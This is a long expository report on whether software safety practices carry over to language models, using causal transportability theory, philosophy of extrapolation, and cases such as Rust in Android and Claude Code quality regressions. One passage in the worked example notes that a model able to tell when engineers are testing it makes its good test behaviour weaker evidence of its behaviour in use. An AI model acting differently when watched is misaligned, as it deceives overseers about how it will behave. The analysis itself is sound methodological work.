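# When Safety Lessons From Conventional Software Transfer to Advanced AI

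## What is being carried over, and between which kinds of system

Over several decades, software engineers and computer-security specialists have developed practices for making programs dependable. They test programs before release, run several versions side by side, prove that code does what it should, and patch the flaws that outsiders report. A practice here means anything engineers do to make a system safer or to learn how safe it is. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use many of the same practices. But most of the evidence that these practices work comes from programs whose instructions people wrote, whereas a language model gets its behaviour mainly from training on data. If a practice has cut failures in a team's conventional programs, should the team expect it to do the same in a language model?

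Google's Android developers now write much of their new low-level code in Rust, a programming language whose compiler (the tool that turns source text into something a machine can run) rejects most code that could read or write the wrong part of memory. Such mistakes have long given attackers a way into programs written in the older languages C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates about 1,000 of these flaws per million lines in Android's C and C++ code and about 0.2 per million lines in its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in roughly five million lines, which the team caught before release. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Neither point seems likely to explain away a gap of more than a thousandfold.

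A company that runs a language model could probably repeat Rust's success in the program that receives users' requests and passes them to the processors, since a compiler can check that program like any other. It could not do the same for false or dangerous answers from the model itself, because those answers come from a very large set of numbers in which the compiler has nothing to reject. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why Rust worked as well as that it did.

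### The four parts of a lesson

A lesson is a causal claim, and a complete one has four parts: the practice, the outcome, the setting, and the reason the practice works. People who call something a "best practice" usually name only the practice. In the Android case, the practice is writing new code in Rust, the outcome is a far lower density of memory flaws, the setting is a large operating system under active development, and the reason is that the compiler blocks the flaws before they ship.

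That omission causes trouble even between software projects. Test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it, is a popular example. Dybå, Sjøberg and Cruzes (2012), in *What Works for Whom, Where, When, and Why?*, discuss a systematic review in which ten studies found that it raised productivity, nine found a decrease, and six found no significant effect. They regard asking simply whether such a practice is better as meaningless, because the answer changes with the setting. An experiment with 295 professional developers found similar variation in pair programming, where two people work on the same code together. Overall, pairs produced 7% more correct solutions but took 84% more effort. Junior pairs improved their correctness by 73%, while senior pairs did 8% worse than seniors working alone.

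Describing every setting in full would not fix this, as Dybå and colleagues show. One published framework lists 170 situational factors, and if each could take only two values, there would be 2^170, or about 1.5 × 10^51, possible settings, far too many to gather evidence for each. The problem becomes manageable when a lesson comes with a stated reason, because an engineer can then ask which few factors the reason depends on. Philosophers of science call these support factors, and the formal theory uses causal graphs called selection diagrams to mark where settings may differ. Reviewers of health and social programmes have worked this way for some time. The *RAMESES publication standards* (2013) call for explanations based on context, mechanism and outcome, in which a programme changes people's circumstances, the change triggers some mechanism, and the mechanism produces the effect.

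The stated reason for a practice can be wrong. Advocates of test-driven development tend to credit the habit of writing the test first. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) analysed 82 data points from 39 professionals working on programming tasks. They measured how long each work cycle lasted, how even the cycles were, whether tests came before code, and how much effort went into tidying existing code. Short, even cycles were associated with better quality and productivity, but the order of test and code had no important influence. The researchers did not assign people to long or short cycles, so some other trait of the steady workers may explain part of the result. Still, a team that copied the test-first rule but let its cycles grow long may well have kept a part of the practice that has no effect.

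Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares this kind of copying to the "cargo cults" of Melanesia. After the Second World War, islanders built bamboo control towers and lit runways in the hope that supply planes would return. They copied what they had seen the troops do, but they had not seen the logistics that brought the planes. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) complains that her field has no systematic understanding of the relative merits of its assurance techniques, and proposes a "field guide" to them. Her sample entries include the properties a technique addresses, its cost, the skill it takes and the confidence it gives, but not why it works, which is what one would most need to know before trying it on a language model.

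### How programs and learned systems come to behave as they do

In conventional software, people or tools they direct have written out the program's behaviour as instructions. This includes code that a language model writes on request, since the result is still instructions that an engineer can read, test and change.

A program that decides whether a shop should refund a purchase might start with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. In this case, it must refund any purchase up to and including day 30 if the customer has a receipt. A programmer turns this into code that compares two dates and checks for a receipt. In a larger program, the refund code would be one module among many, with a defined way of exchanging information with the rest, so an engineer could work on it without reading everything else. Tests then check day 29, day 30 and day 31.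 If day 30 gives the wrong answer, the programmer can trace the problem to a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal to", and change it. Few real projects are this tidy. Shaw points out that specifications are usually incomplete and keep changing, and that much of what clients want never gets written down.

A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from numbers set by training on data. To make a language model, engineers first write code for its architecture, a fixed pattern of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in text and computes the probability *p* that the model assigns to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers −log *p*, which is large when *p* is small, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers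 then train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers or with scores for the answers it produces. These adjustments can produce a model that explains a refund policy without anyone having to write a rule about refunds.

*Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists, among the differences from traditional software, that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. This difference is less fundamental than it looks, because the model computes probabilities and ordinary software then uses them to pick the next word at random. Engineers can remove most of the variation by making that choice deterministic. Even then, the weights would contain no line about day 30 for anyone to correct.

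Finally, developers put ordinary software around the model. This software adds a system prompt (standing instructions in plain language, placed before the user's message), fetches documents, stores the conversation, and lets the model's output trigger actions such as running a program.

### Faults and failures

Judging whether a practice "cut failures" requires a definition of failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a standard one. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the judged or supposed cause. Faults can lie dormant. The wrong comparison in the refund program, for example, does no harm until a customer turns up on day 30. When a fault becomes active, it puts the system into a wrong internal state, called an "error". Many errors never reach the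 user.

Usage of "error" varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a different standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which an error can be the human mistake that leads to the fault. It is safer to avoid "error" and keep "fault" for the cause and "failure" for the bad result.

A system can fail while doing exactly what its specification requires. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Shaw retells a case in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was programmed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The plant's engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the settings in their software, including the position of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer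 had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated. Such cases matter for learned systems because these often have no complete specification, yet people still have good reason to call some of their answers failures.

The words "fault" and "failure" apply fairly easily to learned systems. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts text with the wrong meaning as a failure, and looks for faults in the algorithm, the design of the model and the quality of the data. But engineers also tend to assume that a fault has a location where someone can change it, and that assumption is much less safe for learned systems. If a model gives bad refund advice because it was trained on thousands of web pages that did the same, the fault is in the data, and its effects may be spread across many weights.

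### Whether AI "is software"

Differences like these have led some people to deny that AI is software. David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued in 2024 that it isn't, because developers choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm then grows a model out of numbers that no human picked. When the model misbehaves, developers train it further or reword the prompt, whereas a programmer would edit the source code.

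Commenters objected that running a model is literally running code, and that the weights are data the code reads. Plenty of ordinary programs mix code with data, produce random outputs and contain unforeseen bugs. Engineers can even write conventional tests for a model if they fix the random choices. One commenter preferred to say that some intuitions about software don't hold for everything software does. Another, gjm, suggested that an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry, which is true but seldom a useful way to explain what someone does.

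David Manheim wrote a follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, with much help from Abram Demski. In it he accepted the chemistry comparison and conceded that the original claim was wrong in this sense. He restated the claim as one about concepts. Someone who insists that software is only hardware in a certain state is correct, but would not have predicted that programming would become a profession with its own ideas. Manheim and Demski think deep learning, the method behind language models, is a shift of similar size. A reader replied that early electronics was also unreliable and hard to debug, and that engineers may yet find ways to build learned systems in separable layers. Manheim was sceptical because many of the problems looked fundamental to him.

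For the purpose of carrying lessons over, I​ do not think the label decides anything.

Manheim and the critics agree that a model runs on code and that some ways of thinking about code fail when applied to it. For each practice, the open question is whether the model has whatever made that practice work in programs.

### Products are mixtures

Manheim also warns against thinking of a model and its surrounding software together as a software product. Yet people use the two in combination. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) describes modern software as a hybrid of deterministic code and probabilistic behaviour, with one product containing source code, weights, prompts and document retrieval. A practice may work on one of these parts and have no effect on another.

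Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks in the spring of 2026 that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, none of which affected the weights. One changed the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful (Willison, 2026). This was a conventional software bug, and a conventional test could check for it by resuming an idle session, taking two turns, and confirming that the clearing happened only once.

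The remaining change was a system prompt instruction to give less wordy answers. Anthropic found that, in combination with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the code, and removed it four days later. No line of code was wrong in this case. The effect of such an instruction on a model's programming depends on the weights and the rest of the prompt, so engineers have to measure the whole product to find it. That was hard, because neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2025) reported a similar case from the previous summer, in which bugs in the infrastructure that routes requests and compiles code degraded Claude's answers. In all these cases users saw only worse answers, from which they could learn little about where the fault was.

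Conventional products also combine code and data. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. Shaw paraphrases the company's initial analysis as saying that it had validated the code in February and released only data since, so the February validation did not cover the faulty file.

### Eight practices and five verdicts

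This report examines eight practices: testing to show that failures are rare, measuring how much of a system the tests have exercised, running several independently built versions, proving that a system meets its specification, keeping instructions apart from data, finding and patching flaws, assuming an intelligent adversary, and arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. All eight are widely used, work by a known mechanism in conventional software, and have at least some evidence from both conventional and learned systems. Test-driven development would not qualify, because its mechanism is in doubt. Because the selection favours well-understood practices, counting the verdicts would not give a fair estimate of how often software engineering practices transfer in general.

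Each case ends in one of five verdicts, which may differ between the model and the code around it:

- The lesson carries over as it stands, because the reason it worked is present in the learned system and the mix of cases is similar.
- It carries over after re-weighting. The reason still holds, but the mix of cases is different and the size of the effect needs correcting. With pair programming, for instance, a firm of mostly junior developers should expect more than the average 7% gain in correctness.
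- It carries over after redesign of the system. The practice needs some condition that the learned system lacks, and engineers know how to build it in.
- It does not carry over, because a necessary condition is missing and nobody knows how to supply it.
- The verdict is undetermined, because the evidence does not yet separate the other four.

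## The formal conditions for carrying a causal finding to a new setting

The verdicts "carries over as it stands" and "carries over after re-weighting" correspond to results in a mathematical theory that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed at the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked when an experiment in one population can be used to predict the effect of the same treatment in another, where nobody has run the experiment. Most of their examples are medical, but the mathematics works for any subject. The treatment can be a software practice, and the populations can be conventional programs and learned systems.

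### Threats and licensing assumptions

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have written about external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside its original setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that this literature consists mainly of "threats", explanations of what may go wrong when people apply a result elsewhere. It is easy to write such a list for language models: their outputs vary, users address them in plain language, and nobody can read their weights. Each item may be true, but the list doesn't settle whether a given practice will work, because any two settings differ in many ways and most of the differences are harmless.

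Pearl and Bareinboim look instead for "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify carrying the result over if they held. They say these are rarer than threats because a researcher who cites threats appears prudent, whereas one who states an assumption invites everyone to think of cases in which it fails. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Licensing assumptions are also technically harder to state, because they require a language that can express exactly where two settings differ, while plain English is good enough for describing a threat. Pearl and Bareinboim use causal diagrams for this purpose.

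### Causal diagrams, do(x) and blocked paths

In a causal diagram, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each node has a mechanism, an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the diagram. The analyst doesn't have to know these equations. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because omitting an arrow from A to B means assuming that A makes no difference to B once B's other causes are fixed.

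In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it ships. Let X be whether a change gets a review and Y whether it later causes a failure. The quantity P(y | x) is the share of changes that cause a failure among those that teams chose to review. This can mislead, because if teams mostly review risky changes, the reviewed ones may fail more often even though review helps. The quantity P(y | do(x)) is the share that would cause a failure if someone imposed review on every change. Formally, do(x) replaces the equation that normally sets X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the diagram, this removes every arrow into X. A randomised experiment has the same effect in practice, because a coin toss decides which changes get reviewed instead of the team's judgement.

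Diagrams also show which variables carry information about which others. A path is any chain of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. If A causes B and B causes C, then A carries information about C, but holding B fixed blocks the path. Holding B fixed also blocks the path when B is a common cause of A and C. When A and C both cause B, the path is blocked at first, and holding B fixed opens it. Suppose a company investigates all changes that failed or touched the payment code, and no others. Any investigated change that didn't touch the payment code must have failed, so the two traits are related in that group even if they are unrelated overall. If a set of variables blocks every path between two nodes, those nodes are independent given that set.

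### Marking where two settings may differ

A selection diagram is a causal diagram that both settings share, with added markers labelled S. An arrow from an S marker to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable may differ between source and target. Where there is no arrow, the analyst assumes the mechanism is the same. Someone who knows nothing about the target would have to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and could then carry nothing over. Leaving arrows out therefore requires knowledge of the target. This raises the worry, which philosophers call the extrapolator's circle, that one must already know the answer for the target before carrying the finding over.

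Now let Z be some measured feature of the cases, such as the kind of fault a change contains. The condition for transport is that, once one has removed the arrows into X, the variables X and Z together block every path from S to Y:

(Y ⊥ S | X, Z), in the diagram without arrows into X

In other words, for someone who knows whether the practice was in force and what kind of case it was, learning which setting the case came from adds nothing about the outcome. If this holds and the practice does not affect Z, then

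P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

Here P refers to the source and P∗ to the target. The experiment in the source gives P(y | do(x), z), the risk under the practice for each kind of case. Observation alone gives P∗(z), the share of each kind of case in the target.

By the law of total probability, the target risk is the sum over z of P∗(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | do(x)). The practice does not affect Z, so P∗(z | do(x)) equals P∗(z). S and Y are independent given X and Z, so the risk for each kind of case is the same in the target as in the source, and P(y | do(x), z) can replace P∗(y | do(x), z).

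Differences between settings in who adopts the practice do not prevent the finding from transferring, because they appear as an arrow from S into X, and the check begins by removing arrows into X.

Demographers have re-weighted figures in this way for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim explain when it is correct. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the effect depends on age and the trial recorded age, the formula applies with Z as age. But suppose the researchers recorded only language proficiency, which tends to vary with age but has no influence on the treatment or the outcome. If proficiency differs between the cities because New Yorkers learn languages younger, while their ages are the same as in Los Angeles, the Los Angeles result holds without adjustment. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, the result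 may need adjusting. The figures for treatment, outcome and proficiency can be the same in both cases, so no statistical analysis of those figures can determine which explanation is correct.

If one company files more bugs under "misunderstood requirement" than another, it may have more bugs of that kind, or its staff may use the label more freely.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tosses a coin to decide which changes to its software get a review, then counts how many changes cause a failure within a month. For simplicity, each change contains exactly one fault before review. The fault is either a local slip, such as the wrong comparison in the refund program, or a misunderstood requirement, such as believing that the 30 days run from delivery when they run from purchase. Reviewers can see a slip in the code, but they mostly miss misunderstandings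 because the code does what its author intended.

| Kind of fault | Failure risk without review | Failure risk with review | Share in source | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slip | 10% | 2% | 80% | 20% |
| Misunderstood requirement | 10% | 9% | 20% | 80% |

In the source, the risk under review is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.4%, so review lowers the risk by 6.6 percentage points. In the target, a company whose programmers are careful but rarely speak to customers, the risk under review is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.6%, so review lowers the risk by only 2.4 points. Review works as well on each kind of fault as before, but a manager who expected 6.6 points might wrongly conclude that the reviewers were doing a bad job.

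The selection diagram for this case is S → Z → Y ← X. The only path from S to Y runs through Z, the kind of fault, and conditioning on Z blocks it.

The shares must describe changes as they arrive for review. Of the 3.4% of reviewed changes that fail in the source, slips account for 1.6 points and misunderstandings for 1.8. Taking the shares from reports of these failures would put slips at 47% instead of the true 80%. The formula would then give a failure rate of 5.7% for the source, where the experiment measured 3.4%. The formula also changes if Z is something the practice alters, such as the number of faults left after review. The weights must then be the distribution Z would have in the target under the practice, which is harder to find out.

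### Direct transport, trivial transport and impossibility

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect directly transportable when it is the same in both settings, so that P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)) and the lesson carries over without adjustment. This happens, for instance, if teams in the target setting differ only in how often they choose to review.

Transport is trivial when data from the target are enough to identify the effect. Suppose S points into Y, but X and Y have no hidden common cause. Analysts can then compare target teams that review with target teams that don't, and the difference is the effect. The experiment in the source contributes nothing to this estimate. Much of the evidence about practices on language models may be of this sort. Engineers who measure a practice directly on a model learn about the model, but they don't carry over a lesson from conventional software.

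Sometimes no method can carry a causal finding to a new setting. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this for a small diagram in which X affects Y, a hidden factor affects both, and S points into Y. Their proof constructs two worlds that look identical in all the available data but differ in the effect of X on Y in the target. In a code review example, half of all projects have a hidden trait, and teams review exactly those projects. In the source, no project fails when teams choose whether to review, and half fail when an experimenter imposes review on all of them or forbids it. In the target, where nobody experiments, every project fails. In one world, target projects fail whatever anyone does. In the other, they fail only when the decision to review matches the trait, so imposing review everywhere would save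 half of them. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these worlds.

Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that, for any selection diagram, either produces a correct formula or identifies the part of the diagram that rules one out. A formula is ruled out when the diagram, experiments in the source and observations in the target are not enough to determine the effect in the target without assumptions about the equations behind the nodes. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis and accept that an analyst who knows more about the equations may be able to carry over more findings.

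### Two ways to break the example

Suppose the target team maintains a chatbot, and its changes are edits to the system prompt. Reviewers read each edit before it goes live. The mix of faults is 80/20, as in the source, but a slip in a prompt is hard to see by reading, as with Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to be less wordy. Say review cuts the failure risk from slips to 8%, rather than to 2% as in the source. The true risk under review is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 9% = 8.2%, but the formula still gives 3.4%.

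On the selection diagram, S now points straight into Y. Re-weighting cannot correct for this, because it changes only how much each source figure counts, and here the 2% itself is wrong for the target. Some pair of weights would happen to produce 8.2%, but nobody could choose it without already knowing the answer. Review worked on slips because people could see them in the text. The target lacks that support factor, so the difference is structural. An arrow from S into the outcome is also right for a model that can tell when engineers are testing it, since its good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

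Analysts can sometimes remove such an arrow by identifying what causes the difference it represents. If review works less well in the target only because reviewers have less time, and both companies record reviewing time, the analyst can add reviewing time to the diagram and re-weight by it as well. This works only if some reviews in the source were as hurried as those in the target.

The example fails in a different way if the target has a kind of fault that never occurred in the source. Suppose the target's faults are 20% slips, 50% misunderstood requirements and 30% bad habits that a model has picked up from its training data. The familiar kinds contribute 0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 9% = 4.9 percentage points to the risk under review. The formula also needs the new kind's risk under review, which can't be estimated from the source. The new kind could contribute anything from 0 to 30 points, so the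 total could be anywhere from 4.9% to 34.9%. Scaling the familiar kinds up to 100% would give 7%, but only by assuming that the new faults have the same average risk as the familiar ones.

The diagram does not show this problem, because its only difference marker points to Z, and Z passes the check. The formula also requires what statisticians call positivity, which means that every kind of case in the target must have had some chance of appearing in the source.

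Knowing something about how review works would narrow the range. Suppose the new faults also cause failures in 10% of changes without review, and that review never makes things worse. The new faults then contribute at most 3 points, so the risk under review lies between 4.9% and 7.9%. This range is still wide, but it shows that review lowers the risk by at least 2.1 points.

### What knowledge of mechanisms can add

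The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt thinks selection diagrams waste this kind of knowledge. Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, objects that the method carries over treated people's outcomes without using how much they differed from untreated people's, so the analyst has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the settings. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, illustrate this with a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in another population, an analyst using a selection diagram can't predict the effect there, though most people would predict none.

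Huitfeldt would carry over the size of the effect, but different measures of size give different predictions. In his thought experiment, a Russian trial assigns some people to play Russian roulette once a year. Of these, 18% die within the year, against 1% of the others. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5% of people die in a year. To predict the death rate if all Norwegians played, we could multiply their risk by 18, as in Russia, which gives 9%. Adding 17 percentage points gives 17.5%, and carrying over the odds ratio gives 9.8%. The survival ratio, which compares the shares of people who live, is about 5/6 in the trial and gives 17.1%. Huitfeldt trusts the survival ratio because it reflects a physical fact, that five of the gun's six chambers are empty.

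Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, accept this reasoning but not the complaint about diagrams. In their version, the trial takes place in Los Angeles, where 17.5% of players and 1% of non-players die, and the target is New York, where 5% die without the game. A diagram with only "game" and "death" in it needs an arrow from S into death, and New York has no players to observe, so prediction fails. But this diagram leaves out what everybody knows about revolvers. Cinelli and Pearl therefore add two nodes, H for all other causes of death and B for the bullet lining up with the barrel, and write down the equation for death:

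Y = H or (X and B)

The difference marker now points only to H. In Los Angeles, 99% of people would have lived without the game, and it killed one in six of them, or 16.5% of the population. New York has the same revolvers, so the predicted death rate there is 5% + (1/6 × 95%) = 20.8%.

The calculation assumes that H and B are independent and, through the "or" in the equation, that the game never saves anyone. Without the second assumption, the answer still lies between 16.8% and 20.8%, provided that the game's chances of killing and of saving someone are the same in both cities. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2016) had proposed describing treatments by these two chances, and Cinelli and Pearl show that a second trial is enough to calculate both. If 25% of players and 10% of non-players die in Chicago, the two trials imply that the game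 kills one in six and saves nobody. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the calculated chance of being saved would be −103%, which is impossible, so the researchers would know that the cities did not share the mechanism.

Cinelli and Pearl also try the method on real trials of vitamin A for children in Indonesia. They use a trial in Aceh, where about 1% of untreated children died, to predict the result in West Java, where over 4% did. The predicted survival with vitamin A was 96.7%, and the West Java trial found 96.8%. The method succeeds here, but the case is simple. If vitamin A never kills a child, the method amounts to assuming that it prevents the same fraction of deaths in both places. They warn that this assumption may fail where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect.

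Code review can be treated the same way. Suppose the target runs its software under harsher conditions, so an unreviewed slip causes a failure 20% of the time, twice as often as in the source. S then points into the outcome, so the formula fails. But if reviewers remove eight slips in ten regardless of the conditions the software later meets, the risk with review should be 4%. Subtracting the 8-point reduction seen in the source would instead give 12%. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, explain when such a ratio is stable. The treatment must work in only one direction, and whatever makes it work must be equally common in both settings and unrelated to the risk without treatment. Review would not meet these requirements if reviewers were best at spotting the slips that harsh conditions bring out.

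For treatments that cause harm, they usually prefer the survival ratio, and the choice can greatly change the predicted risk. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, applying that ratio gives a risk of 3.2%, while applying the survival ratio from the same study gives barely more than 1%.

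Huitfeldt seems right that a selection diagram alone leaves out usable knowledge, and Cinelli and Pearl seem right that an equation for the outcome can restore that knowledge and show when the shortcut fails. Both approaches require knowing how the practice produces its effect. This is easy for a revolver and often feasible for a program, but it is usually much harder for a language model, because nobody can write down how a change to the prompt or the training data leads to a particular answer.

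### A proposal for software engineering

Software engineers have only recently taken an interest in these methods. In April 2026, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues proposed in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* that their field adopt them. They are concerned that many experiments use students because professional developers are expensive to recruit. If an AI assistant helps inexperienced reviewers find defects but does little for experienced ones, an experiment with mostly inexperienced people will overstate the assistant's value to the profession.

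Their method needs a properly randomised experiment and data on how experience, or whatever else changes the effect, is distributed in the profession. At each level of experience, the average effect must be the same inside and outside the experiment, so no unmeasured trait may be changing it. Developers at every level must also have had some chance of taking part, a condition called positivity. Frattini and colleagues therefore conclude that a team with plenty of students should focus on recruiting a few senior engineers. They also warn that years in the job may be a poor measure of experience, and re-weighting by a poor measure won't remove the bias.

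The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of 1,000 developers, about 175 of whom took part in a simulated experiment. The true average effect was 16.7 on an arbitrary scale. Over 50 runs, simply comparing the groups greatly overestimated the effect, and a regression that let it vary linearly with experience still overestimated it. Two transport methods came close. One gives more weight to under-represented types of participant, and its estimates varied a lot between runs. The other predicts results with and without the assistant at each level of experience, then averages over the wider population, and it was more accurate and more stable. Because the researchers generated the data themselves, the simulation is evidence that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but not that real software experiments satisfy those assumptions.

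Frattini and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these methods in software engineering, and they left real cases to future work. Health researchers have already applied the methods to real trials. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* reviews such analyses, including one that carries results over to a national health survey. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has also endorsed a set of principles, *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*. Frattini and colleagues say that use is still limited even in medicine.

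Their proposal also deals with the easier kind of difference, since students and professionals differ mainly in their mix of experience, which re-weighting can correct. Conventional programs and language models often differ in the mechanism by which the practice affects the outcome, and better data on the mix of cases would not correct for that.

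## The dispute over how findings can be carried over

The transport formula gives the right answer whenever its selection diagram is correct. Philosophers of science have mostly argued about how anyone could know whether the diagram is correct, and whether finding out is worth the effort. Their examples come from schools, malaria and cancer research, but an engineer who wants to use code review on a language model's training data has the same problem.

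### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) argues in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* that a randomised experiment supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw from it. If two groups are alike in everything that affects the outcome except the treatment, and the outcome is more common in the treated group, then the treatment must have caused it in some members of that group. This argument is deductive and needs no theory of how the treatment works, but it only covers the people in the experiment. Cartwright calls its conclusion "it works somewhere", whereas a decision-maker needs to know that "it will work for us".

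Cartwright thinks the usual advice, to check that one's own setting resembles the one in the study, relies on the wrong test. Researchers randomise because they don't know all the factors that matter, so they can't easily judge whether two settings share them. A practice can also work in very different settings. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears a blocked airway in almost anyone because it relies on anatomy that nearly everyone shares. In Cartwright's view, researchers should carry over knowledge of what a cause contributes, which can differ from the overall result. For example, a magnet pulls a pin upwards even when gravity keeps the pin from rising.

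Cartwright's best-known example, which appears in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, is about class sizes. Randomised trials in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores barely moved. The widely accepted explanation is that the state made the change everywhere within a year, which doubled the demand for teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. Smaller classes may have helped as much as they did in Tennessee, with the fall in quality cancelling the gain.

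In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright argues that applying a finding in a new place requires evidence of two facts. The practice must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and a complete set of its support factors must be present for at least some individuals in the new place. For a magnet, one support factor is that the object is metal. Together, these facts guarantee only that the practice will help somebody. A decision-maker also has to look for countering causes, such as California's shortage of teachers.

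This position is weakest in its evidence for causal roles. Cartwright admits that nobody has an explicit method for establishing them, even in physics, and that a handful of trials can't establish them without some understanding of why the treatment works. Claims about causal roles are also hard to refute. People would have credited small classes if California's scores had risen, but when they didn't, people still said that small classes helped and that something else did harm. The strength of that explanation depends on independent evidence that teaching got worse.

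Some causes may have no stable contribution because their effect depends on everything else in the situation. Cartwright's disagreement with Pearl stems from this. Pearl's method replaces one equation in a model and keeps the rest, which assumes that the other causes keep working as before. Pearl attributes apparent exceptions to something the analyst has left out of the model. Cartwright replies that nobody could list every structure that might arise once people start to intervene, let alone give each a probability. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to be less wordy, which did harm in combination with other prompt changes, may be the kind of case she has in mind.

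### The extrapolator's circle

Gathering this knowledge about the target can make the original study unnecessary. Suppose a trial found that a treatment works by changing Z, which changes the outcome. To make sure that the treatment will work elsewhere, researchers could confirm both steps there. But then they would already know that it works there, and they could have skipped the trial. The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks raised this problem for animal experiments in the 1990s, and Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

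One way to avoid the circle is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a known reason they shouldn't, which Steel calls simple induction. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, points out that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the two settings.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) argues that re-weighting, which economists also use, doesn't avoid the circle either. Suppose the effect of smaller classes on scores is *b* + *gW*, where *W* is teacher quality and *g* is how much that quality matters. Re-weighting corrects for a different average *W* only if *b* and *g* are the same in both places, and they may not be. Extra tuition, for instance, might increase the benefit of schooling in one place by helping pupils review their lessons, and reduce it in another by exposing them to ridicule.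 The cleanest way to measure *g* in the target would be to vary both class size and teacher quality there, but that experiment would reveal the effect of class size without the original trial.

Steel's remedy is comparative process tracing. Researchers learn the full mechanism in the source, where they can experiment, and then check the target only at the stages where it is likely to differ from the source. A relevant difference early in a causal chain also affects later stages, so checking one late stage can replace checking several earlier ones, as long as every route from cause to outcome passes through it.

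His main case is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on food, which causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, another major cause, and feeding the poison to volunteers would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. In rats, the poison bound to DNA in the liver and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that humans resembled rats at the stage that mattered, without having to trace a human cancer from beginning to end.

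Khosrowi doubts that this will help economists much. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, and the question was what had caused it, but policy-makers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the target. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, but people in another region might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, the region's statistics can't show how people would use one. Khosrowi suggests testing the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use the nets. Their answers may be unreliable, but they provide some evidence about the mechanism without a trial of the nets.

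Steel's shortcut is also harder to use when a cause works along several paths. Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, discusses a standard example in which contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. Weinberger argues that researchers can measure the effect along one path without identifying all the others. This helps them find where two populations differ, but the total effect in the target population still depends on every path.

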